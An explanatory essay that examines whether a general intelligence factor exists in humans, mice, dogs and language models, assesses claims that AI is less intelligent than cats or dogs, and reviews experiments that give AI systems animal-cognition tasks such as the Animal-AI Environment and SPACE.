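The first component accounts for 1/k of the variance even when k tests are unrelated, so a share of 20% on five tests is not evidence of a general factor. Factor analysis, a related method, leaves out the variance specific to each test and would put the share at 60% for the same table. Some researchers count only the variance that the tests have in common, and by that measure the general factor would account for all of it. Percentages from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

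People's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average (Ilić and Gignac, 2024, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*). The first component of these scores typically explains 40 to 60% of the variance (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). Test batteries that different psychologists built independently yield general factors that correlate with one another at more than 0.95. People's scores on the general factor also help predict their education, job performance and health.

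### Rival explanations of the human factor

Spearman thought all the tests draw on one capacity, a kind of mental energy. If each test correlates at about 0.77 with that capacity and the tests share nothing else, any two of them will correlate at 0.6, as in the table.

Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that the mind has many small processes and that each test uses a sample of them. Suppose there are 100 unrelated processes and each test draws on 60 at random. Two tests will have about 36 processes in common, and their correlation will be about 36/60, or 0.6. These correlations produce the same table and the same 73% without any general capacity. Process overlap theory, which is more recent, also explains the correlations by processes that tests share.

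In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues suggested that abilities help each other grow. For example, a child who reads well gets more out of arithmetic lessons, so abilities that start out unrelated become correlated by adulthood.

Correlations measured at one point in time cannot show which of these explanations is correct. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a real capacity that causes it. Thomson and van der Maas accept that the pattern exists but deny that such a capacity causes it. On their view, a *g* score is a useful summary of test performance, much as a price index summarizes prices without making them rise. So even in people, where the evidence is best, the general factor does not establish that there is one thing to measure.

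### General factors in mice and dogs

The best-known animal study is *Individual Differences in the Expression of a "General" Learning Ability in Mice* (Matzel, Han and colleagues, 2003). According to a later article from the same group, *The causes of variation in learning and behavior*, the researchers gave 56 mice five learning tasks that made different demands on the senses and on movement. The mice had to associate a signal with something unpleasant, hold back from an action that had unpleasant results, keep track of their own route, tell smells apart and find their way around a space. Most laboratory mice are nearly identical genetically, so the group chose a more varied strain to get larger differences between individuals. Scores on all five tasks correlated positively, and one factor explained 38% of the variance.

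The 38% is close to the human range, but even five unrelated tasks would give a first component that explains at least 20% of the variance. If the 38% is a component's share, as in the group's later work, the average correlation between tasks was at most about 0.2, less than half the human figure. *A Dopaminergic Gene Cluster in the Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Performance* replicates the result in the laboratory, reporting 41 to 42% in two separate groups of 30 mice.

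Arden and Adams (2016), in *A general intelligence factor in dogs*, tested 68 border collies on getting round a barrier in four different layouts, following a person's pointing and choosing the larger of two quantities. The best-fitting model had a general factor above three narrower ones, for detour speed, choice speed and choice accuracy. The general factor accounted for only 17% of the variance. More recent work on dogs also finds a common factor, but *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* calls it only a statistical construct for now, which needs validation before anyone interprets it as general intelligence. In a 2017 review of the animal literature, Judith Burkart and two colleagues similarly found the studies of rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence but wanted independent evidence that the factor measures it.

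Some species don't show the pattern. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* reports no significant correlations between tasks, and the first component explains about 20% of the variance. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, note that most of the birds researchers have tested resemble laboratory mice, but song sparrows are an exception.

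Factor scores for *g* cannot place different species on one scale. *Dopamine D1 receptor density in the mPFC responds to cognitive demands* explains that a mouse's factor score estimates its ability relative to the other mice in the sample. IQ works the same way, with 100 defined as the human average. If every mouse had scored 20 points lower on every task, the correlations and factor scores would stay the same. Knowing that a mouse is far above average for mice and a collie is average for collies therefore does not show which is more intelligent. The factors may also reflect different processes. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions a proposal that animals' scores depend more on learning by association, and people's more on working out rules.

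Analysing two species' scores on the same tests together creates a different problem, because a gap between their averages can produce a general factor by itself. For example, two groups of equal size might take tests that are uncorrelated within each group, with one group scoring about 2.4 standard deviations higher on every test. (A standard deviation measures how far individual scores spread around their average.) In the combined sample, every pair of tests correlates at 0.6, and the first component explains 73% of the variance, but this factor measures only which group a subject belongs to. Studies of AI face this problem because they combine older and newer models.

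### General factors in language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), an early analysis of 29 models and 27 tasks, found three factors, according to Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026). Another team found eight factors in a different sample. The number of factors found depends partly on the rule for deciding when a further factor is too weak to count.

Ilić and Gignac used far more data, downloading results for 3,862 models from a public leaderboard in March 2024. Many of the models were slight variations on one another, so they removed near-duplicates by comparing scores, names and sizes, which left 591. The twelve tests covered reasoning, reading, mathematics and specialised knowledge, categories from a standard model of human abilities. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and the general factor explained 66% of the variance.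 A weaker second factor linked the reading and knowledge tests.

The general factor is stronger in the models than in people, but part of the difference comes from the tests. Many had hundreds of questions or more, which makes scores very reliable and so allows higher correlations. Even among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The battery was also narrow, with no tests of spatial ability, memory span or speed. Its three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or more, so the battery in effect counted one ability three times. The choice of tests affects the size of the general factor, just as the mix of tasks affects a system's average score.

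Several analyses from 2026 use other models and tests. Krakauer used five well-known benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for AI) on general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and PhD-level science. Zhu used a leaderboard from July 2026 that includes tests of paid professional work. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used an earlier version of the same leaderboard. *AGC-Bench* (2026) measured creativity in six domains, and *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) covered only cybersecurity.

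| Source | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 82% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 | 95% |

The first two figures come from factor analysis and the others from principal component analysis or something close to it, which exaggerates the contrast. The average correlation in Ilić and Gignac's data is 0.73, so a first component would explain at least 75% of the variance. The highest share comes from the narrowest set of tests and the fewest models, so a high percentage does not by itself indicate broad ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its 75% partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which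 seem to measure the same thing.

*JE-IRT* (2025) provides some evidence against a general factor in AI models. It uses the answers of 112 models to individual questions to place each model in a space with many dimensions, and finds that the differences between models are spread fairly evenly over those dimensions. But the spread grew when the method was given more dimensions, so it may partly reflect the method. Models could also differ in many ways on single questions and still rank in much the same order on whole tests.

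Ilić and Gignac named their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. The distinction comes from Gignac and Szodorai's *Defining intelligence* (2024), which treats intelligence as the capacity to succeed at new tasks. Someone who has practised a type of problem for years shows expertise when they solve another of the same type. Gignac and Szodorai think the evidence favours achievement, since language models train on enormous amounts of text, including much that resembles the tests. A general factor cannot settle the question, because broad training would raise scores on many tests whether or not a model could handle new tasks.

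### Why AI models are not a natural population

Language models are products that their makers try to improve at many things at once, whereas people in a psychological study are sampled from a population that nobody designed. A developer that adds mathematics, programming and science to a model's training data will raise its scores in all three, even if the skills have nothing in common inside the model.

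Later models also tend to be better at everything, which can produce a general factor in the same way as the two groups described above. Krakauer checked this by removing the trend over time from each benchmark. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, but all the correlations stayed positive. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the general factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from a slight rise to a fall of 33 points. Release dates seem to account for part of the factor and to leave much of it unexplained.

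Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for model size. After controlling for size, Kearns found that the average correlation between 19 reasoning and language tasks dropped from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the human figure. Kearns also built a statistical model that rescales the scores and includes size, and it has two large factors instead of a single dominant one. But a version with the same rescaling and without size gave almost the same result, so the rescaling seems to explain most of the change.

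It is also unclear whether researchers should remove the effect of size. If bigger models are better at almost everything because they are bigger, size may be a cause of general ability rather than a distortion of the measurement. The same goes for release date, since newer models really are better. Controlling for either variable answers the narrower question of whether models of the same size or age still differ in some general way, which they do, though to a lesser degree.

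Many entries on public leaderboards are modified or merged versions of a few base models, as Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Cartography*, so treating them as independent subjects distorts the results. They analysed more than 4,000 models, allowed for who had submitted each one, and still found a strong general factor that rises with model size. They also found that, after removing the effect of general ability, some training that improves instruction-following is associated with lower scores on a test of reasoning about stories. Developers may therefore be able to raise one ability while lowering another.

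Shared training data is harder to correct for, because developers seldom publish what they used. Tuning to known benchmarks is a similar problem, because companies compete on the same short list of tests, and a company that tunes its models for one usually does so for the others.

### Krakauer's claim that the factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI rose and then fell. The evidence comes from grouping the models by release period and repeating the analysis for each group, using four of the five benchmarks and leaving out PhD-level science.

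| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer's explanation is that developers used to take one approach, training ever larger models on ever more data, and then began to specialise.

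However, the 64% comes from too few models to support any conclusion. Four models can differ from one another in only three independent ways, so even unrelated scores would give a first component of about 60% on average. Krakauer acknowledges that the last period has too few models for a significance test. With eight models, random scores would exceed 61% only one time in twenty, so the 92% is a real effect. On all five benchmarks, the component fell from 92% to 77% between the first two periods, with seven models in each. This is better evidence of a decline, but one or two unusual models could account for much of it. Saturation could also have caused the decline, because once most models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, the remaining differences are largely noise, which weakens the correlations between benchmarks.

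Zhu's figures, from nearly two years after the first reasoning models, show no collapse in the correlations between benchmarks, which averaged 0.79. The standard test for the number of factors found just one, both before and after adjusting for release date. Several factors together predicted a model's score on an economic benchmark slightly better than a plain average of its other scores did, explaining 81% of the variance instead of 77%. This held only for the simpler statistical methods, which also fitted best. Models seem to have some specialised strengths, but these are small compared with the differences in overall ability.

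Krakauer also reports that the benchmarks correlate negatively, at −0.24 on average, after the general factor is subtracted. The subtraction itself produces this result. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the factor, so what remains of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this forces the average correlation to about −0.25 whatever the models are like, so the average is not evidence for Krakauer's interpretation that models gain one ability at the expense of another. The correlations between particular benchmarks are more informative. Models that do relatively well on competition mathematics also tend to do relatively well on PhD-level science, and the same is true of school arithmetic and programming, though the evidence is from only 19 models.

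### Generality without a level

Gignac and Szodorai propose to define artificial general intelligence by the shared variance. They see no reason to reserve "general" for systems as capable as a human, because *g* appears in people at every level of ability. By that definition, a population of weak models could have general intelligence. The models Ilić and Gignac tested answered only 49% of the questions correctly on average, but their general factor was stronger than the human one.

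A strong general factor is also compatible with a jagged profile. For example, three models might score 90, 80 and 70 on history and 30, 20 and 10 on spatial puzzles, while people average 60 on both. The two tests correlate perfectly across the models, yet every model scores above the human average in history and well below it on the puzzles. The correlation shows that the models rank in the same order on both tests, but not how they compare with people.

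The general factor also does not settle how to weight the abilities. A first component supplies weights, but they depend on which tests and models are in the sample. Krakauer uses such weights to rate 19 models from 0 to 100, where 0 is the weakest (Llama 2 70B Chat, from 2023) and 100 is the strongest (OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024). A stronger model would move the top of the scale, and no point on the scale corresponds to a human.

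## The claim that AI is less intelligent than a dog or a cat

The correlations behind a general factor of intelligence cannot show whether a collie is more intelligent than a mouse, and they cannot rank a chatbot either. Yann LeCun has nevertheless ranked AI below cats and dogs since at least February 2023, when he posted that cat-level and dog-level AI would have to come before human-level AI and that "we are nowhere near that". Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) quotes the post and the reasons LeCun gave in Dubai a year later. He said that a cat can remember, understand the physical world, plan complex actions and do some reasoning "much better than the biggest LLMs".

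LeCun thinks AI lacks a world model. In an April 2026 lecture, he defined this as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). A machine with a good world model can plan by comparing the predicted results of several actions before acting. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over a billion dollars to build such models. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, describes them as AI meant to understand the physical world the way a child or an animal does.

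LeCun has also compared the size of LLMs with that of a cat's brain. A cat's brain has about 800 million neurons with some 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion connections. GPT-4 reportedly had about 1.76 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. LeCun concluded that LLMs are already as big as a cat's brain, so matching a cat's intelligence must require a new idea. The linguist Mark Liberman objected on Language Log that a real connection between neurons is far more complicated than a parameter, which would make the cat's brain the larger of the two. Readers pointed out that much of a cat's brain handles sight, movement and the heartbeat, which would make the comparable part smaller. These objections make the match in size weak evidence for any conclusion.

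LeCun made the latest version of the claim on 22 November 2026, in reply to Elon Musk's declaration that superintelligence had arrived. Anthropic's model Claude and a mathematician at the company had just proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes LeCun as calling it "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", since cars still cannot drive themselves everywhere a person can, and no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do without training. "And let's not talk about cats," he added.

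### Which examples still hold

Newer systems have made the claim about reasoning outdated. After the Riemann proof, it is not plausible that a cat reasons better than the best language models, unless "reasoning" means only reasoning about physical things.

LeCun's driving example is a good argument that machines learn inefficiently, but it does not show that they cannot learn to drive. He observed that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while car makers have billions of hours of data. One user replied that driverless cars already carry paying passengers, which is true, although they do not yet go everywhere. Another replied that the 17-year-old had 17 years of training. LeCun could agree, because his argument is that those years supply a model of the physical world. They also amount to only about 100,000 waking hours, so car makers still have at least ten thousand times as much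 data.

LeCun's dishwasher example has held up better. TheWrap reported in June 2023 that he contrasted AI's ability to pass the bar exam with its inability to learn to load a dishwasher, and concluded that AI had not reached even "dog intelligence". In 2026 *Pametniji od pacova*, a Serbian news article from Kurir, still listed loading a dishwasher and ironing among the tasks that are surprisingly hard to train robots to do, though this is a weaker claim than saying AI cannot learn them.

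Dogs and cats can't load a dishwasher or drive a car either, so these examples compare AI with people. Showing that AI is less intelligent than a dog requires a task that dogs do well and AI does badly, such as running over rough ground or catching a ball in an unfamiliar garden.

In laboratory tests, pets show less understanding of physical objects than LeCun suggests. Lea and Osthaus's review *In what sense are dogs special?* (2018) concludes that dogs show little or no insight into physical problems. They can pull a single straight string to get a treat, but they fail when several strings cross or run at an angle. Most do not work out that a tube will guide a falling object to a particular place. Dogs can learn many such tasks with training, whereas children past a certain age solve them at the first attempt. A dog can therefore move around very skillfully while understanding little about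 how objects are connected. The evidence for planning is better in some birds than in cats. New Caledonian crows can plan three steps ahead, using one tool to get another that they then use to get food, even when they cannot see the later steps.

### The four-year-old's data and Moravec's paradox

LeCun's main argument for why LLMs fall short compares the amount of data they train on with the amount a child sees. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report from 30 November, gives the calculation. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At about three bytes each, they total somewhat under 100 terabytes, and a person would need thousands of years to read them all. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerves, or 115 terabytes in total. A small child has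 therefore seen as much data as the largest LLM has read. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The arithmetic is correct, but it does not establish the conclusion on its own. If the two amounts of data are about equal, the amount cannot explain why the child understands the physical world better. The difference would have to come from the kind of data or from how the child learns. The figure for sight also counts raw data, most of which repeats what the eye saw a moment earlier. Sight is not essential either, since blind children grow up with human intelligence. LeCun's answer, quoted in Brodsky's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, is that they learn through touch. Developers also now train leading models on images as well as text, so a conclusion about text alone no longer covers them.

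Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Brodsky that AI has used world models since the 1950s, and that recommending them is about as novel as suggesting that mathematics might help physics. Russell also noted that humanity needed tens of thousands of years to get from images on the retina to Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. This is a problem for LeCun's argument. Watching the world may be necessary for human-level intelligence, but it is clearly not enough, since cats have also had retinas for a long time and have not developed physics.

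LeCun also relies on Moravec's paradox, the tendency for skills that are easy for people, such as walking, to be hard for machines. People see and move without noticing how much work both involve, so they underestimate how hard these skills are to build. There are exceptions. People easily recognise objects in photographs, but neural networks now sometimes do it more accurately than people do.

The paradox supports LeCun's view that a cat's abilities are hard to build, but it counts against the claim that they must be built first. If proving theorems is easier to automate than loading a dishwasher, we should expect machines to prove theorems before they can do what a cat does, as they have.

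### Three meanings of "below a dog"

The claim that AI is less intelligent than a dog is partly true if it refers to particular abilities. Dogs move and find their way in unfamiliar places better than any robot, using one small brain that also learns from a few experiences. Engineers can test this version of the claim one ability at a time, without ranking AI and dogs on a single scale of intelligence.

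LeCun's 2023 post said that AI would reach cat-level intelligence before human-level intelligence. This is true by definition if "human-level" includes everything people do with their bodies, because people share many of those abilities with cats. It is a real prediction only if it means that machines cannot acquire distinctively human abilities without the animal ones. Machines already do well on mathematics and law exams without those animal abilities, so the prediction fails there, but it could still hold for other tasks, such as running a household.

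The claim that AI ranks below a dog on one overall scale is the hardest to defend. Liberman adds that cats cannot summarise the news. AI and animals are each far ahead on some tasks, so the ranking depends on how much weight each task gets, and LeCun does not specify any weights. A single scale also fits badly with his view that human intelligence is specialised.

### The scale of nature

Researchers who study animal minds have particular reason to distrust this sort of ladder, because their own field once depended on one. Aristotle ranked nature on a scale, later called the *scala naturae*, that rose from rocks through plants, lower animals and higher animals to humans. Psychologists were still using a version of it in the 1960s. M. E. Bitterman gave goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys similar learning problems and labelled their performance "fishlike" or "ratlike". Turtles were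 ratlike on spatial problems and fishlike on visual ones. Bitterman wrote that new ways of adjusting appear "as we ascend the phyletic scale".

William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell argued in 1969 that species do not form an ascending scale, because evolution is a branching tree with all living species at the tips. *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (Macphail, 1987) summarises and accepts their argument. Rats did not descend from goldfish, and the two lineages have been evolving for the same time since they split, so comparing them cannot reveal the steps by which intelligence evolved. Dewey makes the same point in a psychology textbook, arguing that each species thinks in its own way and that the order rat, cat, monkey, human wrongly suggests that a slightly smarter rat would think like a cat.

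Greenberg still defends a modified scale of levels, based on increasing complexity, and Macphail describes a case in which it would make sense to talk of stages. If each new mental ability could evolve only in animals that already had all the earlier ones, unrelated lineages would pass through the same stages in the same order, and one could properly call some species more advanced than others. LeCun's claim about order holds only if something like this is true of machines, which are not on the evolutionary tree.

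### Macphail's hypothesis and the replies

After surveying the experiments on vertebrates, Macphail drew a more radical conclusion, arguing that nobody had shown any difference in intelligence, in kind or degree, between species other than humans. He thought psychologists should assume these species were equally intelligent until someone demonstrated a difference. He attributed human superiority to an inborn capacity for language.

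The argument depends on what Macphail calls contextual variables. An animal can fail a test because it is not hungry enough, cannot see the signals well, or has wings where the task calls for hands. Experimenters cannot simply make these things equal, since it makes no sense to say that a fish and a rat are equally hungry. Bitterman's remedy was to repeat the test at many levels of hunger and see whether the failure persisted, but this takes so long that few researchers did it.

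One of Macphail's cases shows how an animal's failure on a test can mislead. When rats that had run for 256 food pellets suddenly got only 16, they slowed down and became slower than rats that had always received 16. Goldfish whose reward fell from 40 worms to 4 kept swimming as fast as before. Bitterman inferred that rats expect a particular reward and fish do not. But he later found that goldfish can learn to associate a certain colour with a certain line, the kind of association he had thought they lacked. Rats also do not show the slowdown with every reward. It disappears, for example, when weaker sugar water replaces stronger.

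Most of the published replies in 1987 were hostile. Thomas, in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, complained that Macphail demanded consistent reports of species failing particular tasks, although journals seldom publish failures. The complaint is fair, but it does not provide the evidence Macphail asked for.

A better argument, from Bastos and Taylor's *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020), is that if contextual variables caused all the differences, distantly related species should differ most, because their senses and bodies are least alike. Yet great apes, parrots and members of the crow family all pass the hardest standard test of finding hidden objects, while lemurs and ring doves fail it, even though apes are far more closely related to lemurs than to parrots. It is hard to see how a problem with the test could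 favour exactly these groups, though different teams ran the tests with different methods.

Researchers have since come to agree with Macphail in part. In *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, Colombo and Scarf (2020) accept that the intelligence of nonhuman vertebrates does not differ in kind, but think that it differs in degree. In *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence: Macphail Revisited*, Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021) report that most contributors to a collection on the subject took the same view. Bastos and Taylor, however, think that nobody has tested differences in kind well enough.

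If Macphail was right that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, "cat-level AI" is no more ambitious a goal than "goldfish-level AI". Even if he was wrong, comparing species is difficult. Psychologists can test two species in the same maze, yet they have argued for decades over whether one is more intelligent. Comparing a dog with a program is harder still, because the program has no body, hunger or eyes.

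### Hidden objects: performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish performance, what a subject does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. Tests of object permanence, the understanding that hidden things still exist, show how much the two can differ. In the hardest version, an experimenter puts a treat in a small container, moves the container behind a screen, secretly leaves the treat there and shows the subject that the container is empty. The subject has to infer where the treat went. Children become able to do this between 18 and 24 months of age.

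Dogs often do badly on tests that require them to track a treat moved out of sight in a container. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) uses this as an example of researchers underrating an animal because of a flawed test, since dogs get distracted by the container and follow it instead of the treat. In *The use of a displacement device negatively affects the performance of dogs*, Müller, Riemer and colleagues (2014) found that using such a container hurt dogs' performance even in the easier, visible version of the task.

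The history is more mixed than Voudouris and colleagues suggest. According to Lea and Osthaus, early experimenters claimed that dogs passed the hardest version, some at only eight weeks old. Doubts came later, and most recent experimenters think that dogs that succeed rely on learned associations rather than keeping the hidden object in mind. Other researchers used a different test, in which a dog watched someone put a treat in a box at one end of a beam and then rotate the beam. Some dogs still chose the correct box after a delay, which suggests that they remembered where the treat was. Because of the container, failure is weak evidence that dogs lack the ability, but researchers still dispute whether they have it.

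Cats can fail for even simpler reasons, such as lack of interest. In *Object permanence in domestic cats (Felis catus) using violation-of-expectancy*, Forman, Rowe and Leavens (2025) tested 18 cats at home by hiding a favourite toy in one of two boxes while the cat watched. The cats failed to find it 56% of the time, and in 42% of those failures the cat made no attempt. Earlier studies had shown that cats can find objects hidden this way, so many of these cats may have failed because they didn't care about finding the toy, rather than because they thought it had stopped existing.

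### Clever Hans and the parallels in AI

The opposite mistake is to credit a subject with an ability it lacks. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans impressed many scientists by answering sums with taps of his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of sight. Hans was very good at reading the tiny, unconscious movements people made as his taps approached the right number, but he was not doing arithmetic.

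Voudouris and colleagues argue that AI researchers make both mistakes. Their example of a hidden ability is adding large numbers, which LLMs have often failed to do. An LLM receives text as tokens, and a common number such as 100 may be a single token. Suppose a model has to add 12345 and 678, and its software splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left. The model receives 123 and 45 for the first number and 678 for the second, so the digits it must add do not line up. Splitting from the right gives 12 and 345, and 345 lines up with 678. Voudouris and colleagues cite research in which this change greatly improved models' arithmetic. Tokens also help explain why chatbots used to miscount the letter R in "strawberry", a failure that one of LeCun's critics on X admitted to mocking in 2024.

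Voudouris and colleagues use image recognition as their example of an imitated ability. Tiny alterations to a photograph can make otherwise very accurate networks misidentify it. They conclude that the networks rely mostly on surface features such as texture, much as Hans relied on body language. They cite the same 2019 experiments by Ilyas and colleagues that Chilson and Schwitzgebel use to defend such networks. The two sides disagree about whether naming objects by features that people miss counts as recognising them. Accuracy on ordinary photographs cannot settle this, because it would be expected under both explanations.

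Tests of LeCun's claim can underestimate or overestimate what AI understands. A chatbot cannot load a dishwasher partly because it has no hands, so its failure reveals little about its understanding. Another of LeCun's examples, reported by Kurir, is a pencil standing upright on a fingertip. A small child knows that it will fall when released, though nobody can predict which way. Current chatbots can also explain this, but they may be repeating one of many descriptions of falling pencils in their training data. A fairer test would use unfamiliar objects in arrangements that nobody has written about, and would require an action as well as an explanation.

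## Experiments that give AI systems the tasks used with animals

The Animal-AI Environment is a simulated laboratory in which a program has to act on the objects it sees rather than describe them. A group based mainly at the University of Cambridge released it in 2019 so that researchers could give AI systems the kinds of problems psychologists had given crows, chimpanzees, rats and other animals. It removes one of the difficulties Macphail raised about comparing species, because every program has the same simulated body and is offered the same rewards.

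### The 900 Animal-AI tasks

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a square, fenced arena 40 units wide. The agent is a ball one unit across that sees the arena from its own position. At each step it can move forwards, backwards or not at all, and turn 6 degrees left, 6 degrees right or not at all, giving nine possible actions. Green and yellow balls represent food. Touching a green ball earns reward and ends the trial, while touching a yellow one earns reward and lets the trial continue. Red balls and red patches of floor end the trial with a loss. The agent also loses a little reward at every step. This penalty replaces the hunger of laboratory animals, which often go without food before a test so that they will hurry. The agent passes if its total reward reaches the task's pass mark.

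In one kind of detour task, the agent can see a green ball behind a transparent wall but hits the wall if it goes straight towards the ball. It has to turn away from the ball, go past the end of the wall and come back. Suppose reaching the ball adds 1 to the score, and each step subtracts 1/500, up to a limit of 500 steps. An agent that needs 200 steps scores 1 − 200/500 = 0.6, and one that pushes against the wall until time runs out scores −1. With a pass mark of 0.5, only the first agent passes. Arden and Adams gave their border collies the same kind of problem with real barriers.

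The first of the ten levels has food in an open arena, and the second requires the agent to choose between rewards. Later levels add obstacles, danger zones, food whose presence the agent has to infer, familiar tasks in new colours and shapes, and periods of darkness. The last three test object permanence, judgements of quantity, and the use of blocks as tools. Each level has 30 tasks, and each task has three variants that differ in details such as the agent's starting position, for a total of 900. The variants help to identify agents that have learned a trick for one layout.

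### Children against trained agents

In the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics, teams knew which objects could appear but had not seen the tasks when they submitted their agents. Most used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) compares 30 of these agents with 52 children aged 6 to 10, but not with animals, on 40 of the tasks, four from each of the ten levels.

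The median child earned 63% of the available points and the median agent 35%. The two groups did about equally well on the two easiest levels, and the children did better on the other eight. The two best agents, Trrrrr and ironbar, scored at the 22nd percentile of the children. Trrrrr's developers had rewarded it for moving upwards, so it sought out ramps, yet it failed both ramp tasks in level 3. Tool use was hard for both groups.

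The conditions differed for the children and the agents. The children had twice as long for each task, because they had to react to a screen and press keys. They also watched a short video, practised, and could learn from one task to the next. The agents received their own speed as a number, which may be why the best two beat the average child on some of the tasks in darkness. Among the children, age made no clear difference, but experience with video games seemed to help, so the test partly measured skill with the controls.

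The most informative result is that the agents did much worse at fetching a reward when the walls, floor and ceiling had unusual colours. The colours should not have mattered, and the task was otherwise as simple as one the agents could do. The children coped with such changes. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* also suggests that swapping the positions of agent and reward around a barrier made the agents do worse, but the evidence is thin. It compares each version with a third task and finds a significant difference for one (p = 0.03) but not for the other (p = 0.054). These p-values are too close to show that the two versions differ from each other.

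Dreamer-v3, a newer learning program that had set a record in the game Minecraft, did not overtake the earlier winners. Voudouris and colleagues trained it for 25 million steps and included one variant of every task, an advantage the competitors never had, but it would have placed only 25th of 64. A set of hand-written rules would have placed 27th. PPO, a standard learning method, would have placed 61st, one place below an agent that acted at random. Trrrrr also used a form of PPO, but with a custom design and 70 million steps of training, so the training mattered at least as much as the method.

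### Language models in the arena and in SPACE

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, gave the same 40 tasks to three LLMs that accept images: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models received a picture of the arena and replied with short scripts, such as one to turn 90 degrees and go forward 10 units. Each model tried every task three times. The models passed some tasks on the first two levels and very few after that. The children did better than the models on every level, and no model did better than the ten best competition agents on any level. Adding a worked example with pictures to the instructions made no clear difference.

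Some of these failures probably came from poor steering, since a model could know that the ball was behind the wall and still fail to reach it. A model got one picture at the end of each script, so if it turned right round it could miss a ball at its side. It also had at most 30 scripts per trial, while the children and the trained agents could adjust their course at every moment. The models often lined up with a ball, narrowly missed it and then had to turn round and try again. They also started each task afresh, because keeping a record of all 40 would have cost too much.

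SPACE, a benchmark from Apple, tests knowledge of places more directly. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2024) reports results for GPT-4o, GPT-4v, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a range of open models, which anyone can download and run. In five of SPACE's fifteen tasks, the model watches a walk through an unfamiliar environment. It then must work out directions and distances between landmarks, pick the correct map out of four, retrace the route, or find a shortcut. The shortcut task comes from Edward Tolman's work with rats in the 1940s. A rat that takes a shortcut it has never walked before must know more than a memorised series of turns.

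These are the scores in percent when the models saw the walk in first-person view:

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4v | Chance | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions | 32.0 | 29.0 | 29.7 | 25 | 82.8 |
| Distances | 36.5 | 34.4 | 31.9 | 25 | 83.2 |
| Choosing a map | 33.3 | 27.5 | 20.0 | 25 | 96.6 |
| Retracing the route | 6.6 | 7.4 | 1.6 | 0 | Not tested |
| Finding a shortcut | 6.4 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0 | Not tested |

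The scores in the last two rows also penalise detours, so a model that reaches the goal by a path twice as long as necessary gets half the full score.

Part of the models' difficulty was visual. When they received a simple overhead picture of their surroundings instead, GPT-4o's shortcut score rose from 6.4% to 25.9%. That is still poor, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of animals' spatial intelligence. However, no animals took the SPACE tests, and their multiple-choice question about the angle between two landmarks comes from research on people. The comparison with animals therefore depends mainly on the route and shortcut tasks, and on decades of separate studies in which animals solved similar problems.

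All the models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. A newer benchmark, CheeseBench, gives some idea of how much has changed, but it uses mazes drawn in text and does not repeat the first-person tests.

### CheeseBench

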